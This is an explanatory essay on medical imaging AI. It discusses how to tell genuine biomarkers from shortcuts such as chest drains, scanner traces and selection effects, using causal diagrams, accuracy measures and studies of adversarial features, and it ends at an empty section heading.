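# Signals in Clinical AI That Doctors Cannot See: Telling Genuine Biomarkers from Shortcuts

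## Background: biomarkers, shortcuts and predictions no clinician can make

Some medical AI models make predictions that no clinician can make from the same scans, heart traces or tissue slides. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists cannot readily do. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* (Dartmouth Health) describes models that "predict" from a knee X-ray whether the patient drinks beer.

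The retinal model may have detected a difference between male and female eyes that anatomists have not yet described. The beer result is not evidence of anything in the knee, because such models can exploit differences between X-ray machines and clinics. Both predictions were accurate, so you cannot tell from accuracy alone which model found biology.

A toy experiment shows why you cannot tell from a good test score which rule a model has learned. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. At least three rules therefore solve the task: look at the shape, count the white pixels, or check the location. All three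 also work on new pictures made the same way, so the network would score well with any of them. The experimenters discovered that it was using location only when they moved the shapes around and its performance dropped to the level of guessing.

Medical studies often test their models this way, on a random share of the data that they kept out of training. A high score on such a test shows that the model did not merely memorise its examples, but it rules out little else.

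### How a model learns from labelled data

Most of these models learn by supervised training. Researchers collect examples, each made of an input (say, a chest X-ray) and a label (disease or no disease). The model turns the input into a number *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability of disease. A formula called the loss then scores the estimate against the label. For yes-or-no labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −log *p* if the patient has the disease and −log(1 − *p*) if not, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than an uncertain one. The training software adjusts the model's internal weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

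During training, the model can learn any pattern that lowers the loss, whether or not it reflects biology. The label records only a yes or a no, not where in the image the reason for it lies.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, showed how heavily a model can rely on a shortcut. They studied pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The drain is visible on the X-ray, but it is a sign that someone has already found the disease and begun to treat it, rather than a feature of the disease itself. Kina and Petersen trained a standard image network on X-rays in which 75% of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of those without pneumothorax had no drain. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is chance and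 1.0 is perfect. The AUC was 0.995 on test images where drain and disease were both present or both absent, and 0.226 on images where only one was present.

That second number is much worse than guessing. In more than three quarters of the pairs, the model ranked a patient with a tube and no pneumothorax above a patient with a pneumothorax and no tube, whom a doctor would most want it to find. The test set had only 100 images, but small errors in the figures would not close a gap this wide.

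Relying on the drain was correct by the standard of the model's training, because loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. If half of the training patients have pneumothorax, Kina and Petersen's proportions imply that 75% of patients with a drain have it, compared with 25% of those without. A model that ignored the drain would therefore have a higher loss. When Kina and Petersen recalibrated the model's outputs separately for patients with and without a drain, as though the disease were equally common in both groups, the AUC was 0.73 on both sets of images. So the model had learned a real signal of pneumothorax as well as the false one, but the effect of the drain had masked the real signal.

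Training can favour a feature that is easy to extract over one that predicts the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). The researchers built artificial data sets with one feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a second, less reliable feature that they amplified. When they amplified it enough, networks relied on the less reliable feature. This bias grew as they added layers to the network, and linear models hardly showed it. A standard image network showed the same bias with pictures of coloured shapes, relying too heavily on the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive. If this carries over to medicine, a network might rely on the traces a scanner leaves across the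 whole image, even when a faint change in tissue predicts the disease better.

### What counts as a biomarker

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) maintain a shared vocabulary called BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools). In the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016), a biomarker is a defined characteristic measured as an indicator of normal biology, a disease process, or the body's response to an exposure or treatment. It can be a molecule in the blood, the appearance of a tissue sample, or a feature of an X-ray. How a patient feels or functions, and whether the patient survives, are outcomes, not biomarkers.

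The working group lists seven categories. A diagnostic biomarker detects or confirms a disease. Clinicians measure a monitoring biomarker repeatedly to follow a disease or to check for the effects of a drug or another exposure. A prognostic biomarker indicates how likely people who already have a disease are to have a clinical event, a recurrence or a worsening, whereas a susceptibility/risk biomarker indicates the potential for disease in people who do not yet have it. Response and safety biomarkers show what a treatment or exposure has done to the body, including harm. The category depends on the patients as much as on the measurement. A pattern in a heart trace would be a prognostic biomarker if it forecast death in people with heart failure, and a susceptibility/risk biomarker if it forecast heart disease in people who seem well.

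The seventh category, the predictive biomarker, causes the most confusion. In machine learning, almost anything that outputs a probability is "predictive". *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses "predictive AI" for any model that estimates a person's chance of having or developing a condition. The regulatory meaning is much narrower. A predictive biomarker identifies people who are more likely than similar people without the biomarker to benefit from, or be harmed by, a particular treatment or exposure.

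Showing that a marker can guide the choice of a drug requires a comparison with patients on another treatment. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (2016) explains why with hypothetical trials. If patients with some marker live longer than others on a new drug, and the same gap appears in a control group on standard treatment, the marker is prognostic. It forecasts survival on either treatment but doesn't help a doctor choose between them. Without the control group, the drug might have seemed to work especially well for patients with the marker. A trial without a control group can also make a useful marker look useless, because patients with and without it may do equally well on the new drug. If those with the marker do worse than the others on standard treatment, the marker is predictive, because they benefit more from the new drug.

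One exception is the melanoma drug vemurafenib. Early evidence that it would not work without a particular mutation in the BRAF gene was so strong that its developers ran the definitive trials only in patients with the mutation. But an AI model that forecasts deaths from ordinary hospital records, without comparing treatments, has at most found a prognostic or risk biomarker, even if its makers call it predictive.

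### Shortcuts, confounders and traces of the machine

Geirhos and colleagues defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In medicine, this definition can miss shortcuts that keep working for a long time. For example, a pneumothorax model that relies on chest drains may keep working at other hospitals, because drains accompany collapsed lungs there too. It is safer to define a shortcut as a pattern that predicts the label in the study data for a reason other than the one the model's users assume. Under this definition, relying on chest drains is a shortcut because users assume the model responds to the lung.

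Shortcuts do not have to be visible. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that networks use high-frequency image patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye. They also noted that larger data sets do not eliminate shortcuts. So the fact that no clinician can see a signal is not evidence of whether it is a genuine biomarker or a shortcut.

Many shortcuts begin with a confounder, a variable that influences both the model's input data and the outcome, and so links them without either causing the other. Age, for example, changes how bones and blood vessels look and raises the risk of death, so a model could appear to detect a person's risk of dying from an X-ray of the hand when it had only estimated their age.

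Other shortcuts are acquisition traces, marks that the device, site, settings or handling leave in the data and that do not come from the patient's body. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists imaging protocols, scanner artifacts and hospital workflows among their sources. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia-detection model that had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance by a metal token that appeared on one hospital's scans. The model made reasonably good predictions by combining the hospital's identity with how common pneumonia was there, although it had learned little about pneumonia.

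However, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a network's internal representation may contain information about the hospital or scanner without the prediction depending on it. It cites an experiment on UNI, a large network for tissue slides. A classifier could identify the source hospital from UNI's features with an AUC of 0.948. After a researcher filtered the features to suppress that information, this AUC fell to 0.579, close to chance, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the disease prediction hardly depended on the hospital information.

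The usual safeguard against shortcuts is external validation. Van Calster and colleagues explain that internal validation tests a model on people from the same population as the training data, while external validation tests it on people from a different place, period or setting where doctors might use it. External validation catches many shortcuts, but *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warned that the same shortcuts can appear in both the original and the outside data, so an external test alone may miss them.

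### What the accuracy figures measure

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the usual measures with ADNEX, a model used before surgery to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study validated it externally on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. Doctors often choose more extensive surgery when the estimated probability is above a threshold of 10%. That amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. At this threshold, the women divided as follows.

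| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (10% or more) | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Low risk (under 10%) | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Both measures group people by whether they have the disease, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction. Positive predictive value is instead the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 414 of 578, or 72%.

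Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. Nearly half of these women had a malignant tumour. If only 5% had one, the positive predictive value would fall to about 12% at the same sensitivity and specificity, so about seven in eight positive results would be false.

AUC needs no threshold. It is calculated by pairing every woman who had a malignant tumour with every woman who had a benign one and counting how often the model gave the malignant case the higher probability. ADNEX did so in 91% of the 199,640 pairs, an AUC of 0.91. Because AUC depends only on ranking, dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though the model would then put every woman's risk at 1% or less.

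Calibration measures whether a model's probabilities are the right size, which AUC does not. Among people given a 20% risk, about 20% should have the disease. The crudest check divides the number of cases observed by the number predicted, which is the sum of the model's probabilities. For ADNEX this ratio was 1.23, meaning there were 23% more malignant tumours than predicted. ADNEX therefore ranked these women well but underestimated their risk on average.

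All of these figures are calculated by comparing the model's predictions with what turned out to be true, without using the image or heart trace itself. Two models whose predicted probabilities match for every patient will therefore get identical scores, even if one responds to diseased tissue and the other to the make of the scanner.

The figures are more informative when researchers calculate them separately for groups of patients. Kina and Petersen found that a pneumothorax model was overconfident for patients with a drain and underconfident for those without, which revealed that it was using drains as a shortcut. But they knew to look for drains, which are visible on an X-ray. When a model uses a pattern that no clinician can perceive, researchers don't know in advance which groups to compare and have to try different groupings.

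In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 of them in detail. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of its questioners.) They found a range of methods for detecting shortcuts and reducing a model's reliance on them, but concluded that most current machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

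## Which causal paths make a signal genuine

Researchers cannot check a model for shortcuts until they have written down what they claim its signal does. For a pneumothorax model, the claim might be that it detects a collapsed lung in patients who haven't been diagnosed yet, by responding to the air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. This claim is specific enough to be proved false. It would be false for a model that relies on chest drains, because undiagnosed patients don't have them.

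The next step is to draw a causal diagram, a set of variables with arrows that show which influences which. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) define an arrow from A to B to mean that forcing A to take different values, with everything else held constant, would change the likelihood of B. For example, when a radiologist sees something suspicious on a scan and refers the patient for a biopsy, the arrow runs from scan to referral because changing the scan would change the referral, but not vice versa.

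A spreadsheet of scans and referrals would show only that the two are correlated. We infer the direction of the causal arrow from knowing how clinics work. Leaving an arrow out is also a strong assumption, because it means that neither variable directly affects the other.

### Mediators, common causes and colliders

A mediator lies on the route from a cause to its effect. A tumour changes the scan and the scan prompts the referral, so the scan is the mediator. If the tumour affects referral only through the scan, then among patients with identical scans, radiologists will refer those with a tumour no more often than those without.

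A common cause, or confounder, affects both variables. Age, for example, affects both how the brain looks on a scan and the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The link that age creates between them disappears when researchers compare people of the same age.

A collider has arrows pointing into it from both variables. Its two causes can be unrelated in the population but related among people who share a value of the collider. Recruitment into a study often has this effect. Suppose that among 1,000 people, 100 have COVID-19 and 100 have a chronic cough from some other condition. The two are unrelated, so 10 people have both. A study enrols the 190 people with at least one of them. All 90 participants without COVID-19 have the chronic cough, since they would not otherwise be in the study, but only 10 of the 100 with COVID-19 have it. A model that recognised the chronic cough and rated everyone without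 it as likely to be infected would have an AUC of 0.95 in the study and 0.5 in the population.

The numbers above are invented, but the problem is real. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2022) warns that recruiting people by their symptoms can create a link between COVID-19 and symptoms that are not specific to it. Recruiting by age or sex can likewise link COVID-19 to those traits. A classifier that learns such a link will fail on people who were not recruited that way.

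### A biomarker need not cause the disease

Most diagnostic signals are effects of the disease, so a signal can be genuine without being a cause. For example, doctors look for the dark band of air that a collapsed lung produces on an X-ray, and for the fever that an infection causes.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls prediction causal when a model predicts an effect from its cause, and anticausal when it predicts a cause from its effect. Reading handwritten digits is the paper's example of anticausal prediction. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the marks on the page, and the model infers the intention from the marks. The paper also mentions the correlation between storks and human births. The number of storks may help to predict the birth rate, but a government could not raise the birth rate by importing storks. Similarly, a marker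 that doctors use only to detect a disease can be an effect of it. The marker has to be a cause only if they hope to prevent the disease by changing the marker.

The direction of prediction also affects what should stay the same from one hospital to another. Write *Y* for the disease and *X* for the image. Bayes' rule gives the probability of disease given the image:

P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*X* | *Y*) × P(*Y*) / P(*X*)

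When the disease causes the image, P(*X* | *Y*) describes how the disease appears in the image, and Schölkopf and colleagues assume that this does not depend on how common the disease is, P(*Y*). Under this assumption, at a hospital where the disease is rarer, P(*X* | *Y*) stays the same while P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of disease given the image, falls. The earlier calculation for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX relied on this assumption because it kept sensitivity and specificity fixed and changed only the share of malignant tumours. The assumption fails if the disease looks different in the new population. Castro and colleagues call this manifestation shift and say nobody can correct for it without strong assumptions about how the appearance has changed.

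They suggest finding the causal direction by imagining that someone had edited the image before anyone assigned the label. If the label for a photograph of a mole comes from a biopsy, editing the photograph would not change the label, so the task is anticausal. If the label is instead a dermatologist's opinion of the photograph, editing could change it, so the task is causal.

A model trained on clinicians' readings of the same images learns to reproduce those readings, so its accuracy is not evidence that it has found something clinicians miss. Evidence of that requires a label from outside the image, such as a biopsy, a blood test or a death. Labels from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may have known the patient's blood results.

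*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes a method that keeps only predictors that cause the outcome. The method suits prognosis from risk factors but not diagnosis, where it would discard symptoms, which are effects of the disease.

Many prognostic signals neither cause the outcome nor result from it, but share a cause with it. For example, a scar in the heart muscle may distort a heart trace today and trigger a fatal rhythm next year. The scar is strictly a confounder, yet it is what the model should be responding to. A signal that shares a cause with the outcome can therefore be genuine, provided that cause is the one the researchers claim the signal reflects.

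### Why the data cannot choose the diagram

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, used causal diagrams to explain how a data set can teach a model the wrong thing even if the training works perfectly. They divide the image into features that the disease produces, *X*<sub>Z</sub>, and features that reveal which group the patient belongs to, *X*<sub>A</sub>. The group can be an age band, a sex or a hospital. A data set has no bias, in their sense, if

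P(*Y* | *X*<sub>Z</sub>, *X*<sub>A</sub>, *S*) = P(*Y* | *X*<sub>Z</sub>, *S*)

where *Y* is the label and *S* is selection into the data set. In words, once you know the disease features, the group features tell you nothing more about the label. If the equation does not hold, a model can lower its loss by learning to recognise the group.

Jones and colleagues give three reasons why it may not hold. The disease may be more common in one group (a prevalence disparity), it may look different there (a presentation disparity), or doctors may label it differently (an annotation disparity). They pair a legitimate example of each with an illegitimate one:

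- **Prevalence.** Alzheimer's disease really is more common in older people. But in a data set from a dermatology clinic, skin cancer may only seem more common in one racial group because of unequal access to the clinic.
- **Presentation.** Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. But a disease may also look different in two regions because doctors in one of them refer patients for ultrasound later.
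- **Annotation.** Doctors reasonably consider a patient's age when they decide between osteoporosis and similar diseases. But software that extracts labels from radiology reports may make more mistakes in Spanish than in English.

Observational data alone can't distinguish the two causal structures in each pair, so someone has to know how the clinic works. As a rough guide, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which doctors use the model, and asking whether the path would still exist there. The path created by late referrals would disappear, but the effect of age on Alzheimer's would remain, so training a model to ignore age would throw away useful information.

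### The paths and their verdicts

The table applies this test to the main ways in which a signal can come to predict a label.

| Path from signal to label | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The disease alters the signal | A melanoma changes the look of the skin | Genuine |
| A cause of the disease alters the signal | Dense breast tissue shows on a mammogram and raises the risk of cancer | Genuine as a sign of risk, but not evidence that the disease is present |
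| Age, or another broad biological cause, alters both | The brain's appearance and the risk of Alzheimer's both change with age | Real, but worth only what it adds to the patient's date of birth |
| Biological proxy | A type of tumour with a recognisable look often carries a certain mutation | Possibly useful for triage, but no substitute for a test of the mutation |
| Treatment already given | A chest drain on an X-ray | Shortcut, if the aim is to find untreated disease |
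| A clinician's suspicion | Staff use a portable scanner for a patient too ill to move | Real information, but the staff already have it |
| Acquisition | Two hospitals process images differently and have different rates of disease | Shortcut |
| Patient selection | The study enrols people for having either the disease or the signal | Shortcut, because the link exists only inside the study |
| Error in the label | Labelling software makes more mistakes at one hospital | Shortcut, which the usual test score will not reveal |

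The rows for age and for a cause of the disease have the same diagram, in which one variable affects both the signal and the disease. Their verdicts differ because a doctor already knows the patient's age but may not know the density of the breast tissue.

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes an example of the path through clinicians' suspicion in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Most were portable scans of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. A network correctly told portable scans made on the wards from those made in the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so recognising the department would help a model to predict it. The two departments used machines from different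 manufacturers, but the researchers noticed the resulting differences only when they looked through the images by hand.

Blood data can carry the same kind of information. Hospitals usually collect routine samples in the early morning, so a test at another hour often means that someone was worried. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the time of day a doctor orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the test result does. A model that uses this pattern detects real danger, but a clinician has already noticed it. The model may also stop working if the hospital changes its routine.

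Zech and colleagues tested the acquisition path with an experiment that comes close to adding and removing an arrow in a causal diagram. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in a collection from the National Institutes of Health (1.2%), so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The researchers then built sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Overall, 5% of patients in each set had pneumonia, and only the split of cases between the two sources varied. With 5% at each source, a trained network had an AUC of 0.739 on new images from the same sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other source, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the same sources but was only 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana data contained just 39 cases of pneumonia, so the AUCs there are imprecise. Still, the researchers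 changed only the link between hospital and disease, and strengthening it made the model appear better on images from the same sources but perform worse on images from elsewhere.

Some of the original gap between the hospitals may have come from the labels. The Mount Sinai labelling software used a looser standard than the other hospitals did, counting an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A model could gain accuracy by learning which hospital had the looser standard. Testing it on more labels of the same kind would not expose this, because they would follow the same standards.

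Selection can be just as hard to notice, because it may happen before anyone thinks of the data as a study. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. On the standard scale anaesthetists use to grade health, patients in class 4 had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in class 1, the healthiest. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data, as a seemingly ordinary precaution, will therefore select an unusually sick group.

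### The chest drain

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, discovered a model's dependence on chest drains by reviewing its mistakes. A radiologist saw that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain, then checked the whole test set and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Drains treat pneumothorax, so the model did worse on untreated patients. These patients needed it most, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

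Drains accompany collapsed lungs, and they may do so at every hospital, as Zech and colleagues point out. But a patient who has just arrived with chest pain does not have a drain yet, so it cannot help with the diagnosis. A researcher searching an archive for past cases of pneumothorax, however, might find drains very helpful.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier test of six models that learn from images paired with text. All six did better on X-rays with drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the image features of one of the six, MedCLIP, and found a small gap, with an AUC of 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without.

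That is less reassuring than it looks, because within each group either everyone had a drain or nobody did, so reliance on drains could hardly change the ranking. The drain labels were also unreliable. Software had produced the labels for patients without pneumothorax, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected.

A model can detect pneumothorax without relying on chest tubes. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that first outlines the lungs and then looks for pneumothorax, partly by examining the patches of the image most likely to contain it. The system performed about equally well with and without chest tubes, and it found real cases that had gone unnoticed in a large collection of X-rays. These results are much closer to the evidence needed to claim early detection.

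### When a proxy is good enough

A biological proxy is a harder case than the drain because it is part of the patient's own body. Suppose a model predicts a mutation from a microscope slide of a tumour, but has learned only to recognise one tumour type with a distinctive look. Of 1,000 tumours, 200 belong to that type, and 120 of those carry the mutation. Only 40 of the other 800 do.

Its AUC would be about 0.83, which many researchers would consider publishable. Within either group of tumours, though, the AUC would be 0.5, because the model cannot tell a mutated tumour from an unmutated one of the same type. Something like this could happen with BRAF mutations in bowel cancer, which often accompany another molecular feature, microsatellite instability.

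Whether the proxy is good enough depends on what the hospital does with it. Using the model to decide which tumours to test first is sensible if the laboratory will eventually test them all. Starting with the 200 flagged tumours would find 120 of the 160 mutations after a fifth of the tests, and the later tests would find the rest. But if the hospital dropped the laboratory test and chose drugs by the model's output, 80 patients would get a drug aimed at a mutation they don't have, and 40 who have the mutation would not get it.

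The proxy also depends on the population. In a population where the mutation was equally common in both tumour types, the model would be useless even for triage, although it would still recognise the types just as well.

### Genuine for which use, and in whom?

These cases suggest that a signal is valid only for a stated use and population. The FDA already takes this approach when it qualifies biomarkers for drug development. It requires a "context of use", which names the biomarker, its purpose and the conditions under which the qualification applies. FDA's *Context of Use* gives narrow examples, including a prognostic biomarker for selecting patients who are likely to be hospitalized during a phase 3 asthma trial and a safety biomarker for sudden drug damage to the kidney tubules of male rats. FDA's *Common Context of Use Deficiencies to Avoid* (2026) lists overly broad statements first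 among the faults in applications.

One could object that this makes "genuine" too relative. If a signal only has to suit a stated use, a developer whose pneumothorax model detects chest drains can rename it a detector of treated pneumothorax and declare it valid.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine learning papers to see what researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition. Far more objected that the correlation would not generalise (44%) or was irrelevant to the task (36%), and others objected that it was harmful or that a human would not use it. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness seems to be "in the eye of the beholder". They also point out that a correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still be useful. For example, moonlight does not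 move the tides, but the phase of the moon affects both, so a model could predict changes in the tide fairly well from how bright the nights are.

The objection is right that people choose what a model is used for, but once they have chosen, whether a signal is genuine for that use is not up to them. Whether doctors insert drains before or after the diagnosis is a fact about hospitals, and no developer can change it by rewording the claim. A developer could accurately rename the model a detector of treated pneumothorax, but hardly any doctor needs one, and the developer could no longer sell it for emergency patients.

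A well-chosen use also cannot turn every useful pattern into a biomarker. A genuine signal has to reach the data through the patient's biology, and it has to hold where doctors will use the model. Only the second condition depends on the use. The make of a scanner might help a hospital predict how many beds it will need, and it would be fine to use it for that, but it would still not be a biomarker. The drain also fails the first condition, even in the archive search where it helps, because the path from the lung to the image runs through a doctor's decision.

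Some disagreement will remain. Jones and colleagues point out that for any data set, one can construct opposing causal models that fit the data equally well. Two cardiologists could therefore draw different diagrams from the same results, and deciding which paths an AI model ought to use can involve ethical as well as medical judgements. But the diagrams show where the cardiologists disagree, and often how to settle it. If one diagram has no path from the scanner to the prediction, then scanning the same patient on two machines should give the same prediction, which a hospital with two machines can check.

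## Whether clinicians must be able to see or understand the signal

A hospital can test a model by scanning a patient on two machines and comparing the predictions, even if none of its doctors can see the pattern that the model uses. Many doctors and philosophers would still want more before relying on such a model. Some want clinicians to be able to see the signal, and others want someone to be able to explain why it predicts the disease. These demands are separate, since a doctor can see a rash without anyone knowing its cause, and biochemists understand hormones that no doctor can see in a tube of blood.

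### Three meanings of "cannot see"

Some signals are too faint for the human eye. An image file stores the brightness of each pixel as a number, and a network can respond to differences in those numbers that no person would notice. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a photograph of a panda that researchers altered so slightly that people saw no difference, but a network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. People miss natural signals too. Many animals have an extra type of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, so plumage that looks drab to us may look striking to another bird.

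A faint signal can become an ordinary biomarker once someone writes a program that measures it, because other laboratories can then repeat the measurement. But compressing an image or smoothing out its graininess can easily create or destroy a faint signal by accident. A sensible check is to process the same scan in several ways and see whether the prediction stays the same.

Other signals are visible, but nobody has thought to look for them. For example, Zech and colleagues could see the differences between the two scanners at Mount Sinai once they went through the images by hand. Buckner also reports an experiment in which Zhou and Firestone showed people images that looked like nonsense but that networks had confidently labelled as objects. When people had to pick the label a computer would have chosen, they did well above chance on most of the images.

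Researchers can check a signal of this kind by describing it to one group of clinicians, then asking that group and a second group that hasn't been given the description to classify new images. If the first group does better, doctors can look at the signal themselves and judge whether it lies in the tissue or elsewhere in the image, such as a corner.

The hardest signals to describe are spread over many small cues. Suppose a model uses 100 independent measurements, each on average 0.2 standard deviations higher in people with the disease. Any one alone gives an AUC of about 0.56, barely better than guessing. When the model adds them up, the average difference between the groups grows 100-fold but the spread grows only tenfold, so the groups end up 2 standard deviations apart and the AUC is 0.92. Removing any single measurement still leaves the AUC at about 0.92.

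When a signal is spread across a hundred cues, no single cue matters on its own, so researchers have to check the signal by testing the whole model under changed conditions. Buckner speculates that networks predict how proteins fold from similar patterns, distributed along the whole protein chain. Some of the cues may come from tissue and others from the scanner, so the model might lose some of its accuracy at a new hospital without failing outright.

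### Invisible patterns that generalise

Researchers at first assumed that a network fooled by invisible changes must have memorised random quirks of its training images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that many of the patterns involved are useful for classifying ordinary pictures. They define a feature *f* as any function that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The label *y* is either +1 or −1. A feature is useful if, for some ρ above 0,

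E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over all images. In words, the feature tends to be high when the label is +1 and low when it is −1. A feature is robustly useful if this stays true even after someone has made the most damaging change δ from a permitted set of small changes. For some γ above 0,

E[min<sub>δ</sub> *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. It helps a model find the right answer on ordinary images, but a tiny alteration to the image can make the feature count against that answer.

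To find out how much a network could learn from non-robust features alone, the researchers took a picture of one thing, such as a dog, and chose another category, such as cat. They changed the pixels very slightly until a trained network classified the dog as a cat, and then labelled the picture "cat". A training set made this way looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. The table shows the share it classified correctly in two standard collections of photographs.

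| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with the new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the new category set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would score 10%. The bottom row is the most striking. If the fixed rule labels every dog as a cat, a network that learns from what people can see will call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The new networks did far better than that, so they must have learned from the invisible changes.

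Two later papers disagree about what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness only in supervised classification, and argues that a real feature should help with other kinds of learning too.

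A more basic limit for medicine is that the test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures. Like an internal test, the experiment therefore shows only that the patterns generalise within those collections. A pattern produced by the cameras would also have passed. The experiment shows that an imperceptible pattern need not be random noise, but it doesn't establish whether the pattern belongs to the things in the pictures.

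### Real pattern or artefact?

Buckner argues that such a pattern may be an artefact, a possibility people overlook when they ask whether it is signal or noise. An artefact is often useful for prediction but arises partly from how the data were recorded or processed. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was, but most of its appearance comes from the lens. Buckner's own example is a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged shape that drifts across the field of vision. The aura perfectly predicted that Buckner was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

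Medical scans have similar artefacts. A metal hip produces streaks on a CT scan, and these are good evidence of the hip even though nothing in the body is shaped like a streak. Such artefacts are harder to classify than marks that come only from how the image was taken, such as the metal token that identified one hospital's X-rays, because the patient's body and the machine produce them together.

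Predictive success can't tell you whether a model has found an artefact. Suppose that, on one make of scanner, a certain change in tissue always produces a certain streak and nothing else does. Then

P(disease | streak) = P(disease | tissue change)

A model that detects the streak and a model that detects the tissue will make the same prediction for each patient scanned on the same make of scanner. Testing more of these patients will not tell the models apart, but testing on a new scanner that removes the streaks would.

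Dismissing a pattern as an artefact because people can't see it would be just as much of a mistake. The bird's plumage has colours that people can't see. Buckner therefore proposes finding out which design choices produce which artefacts, and looking for the same pattern with many different methods. But agreement between networks is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Ilyas and colleagues found that networks with different designs tend to pick up similar non-robust features. Networks trained on the same scans also all have access to the same streaks. Confirmation from a different type of measurement, such as a biopsy, would be much stronger evidence.

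Buckner also suggests intervening. Treating the migraine doesn't change the forest, which shows that the aura isn't part of it. This test is too strict for diagnostic biomarkers, as Buckner partly concedes, because fever is a good sign of infection even though lowering it doesn't cure the infection. Treating the disease and checking whether the signal fades doesn't help either, because an artifact can also depend on the disease, just as lens flare disappears when the lamp is switched off. The useful test is to keep the patient the same and change the machine or the software, which is like changing the lens.

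### Is a good record enough?

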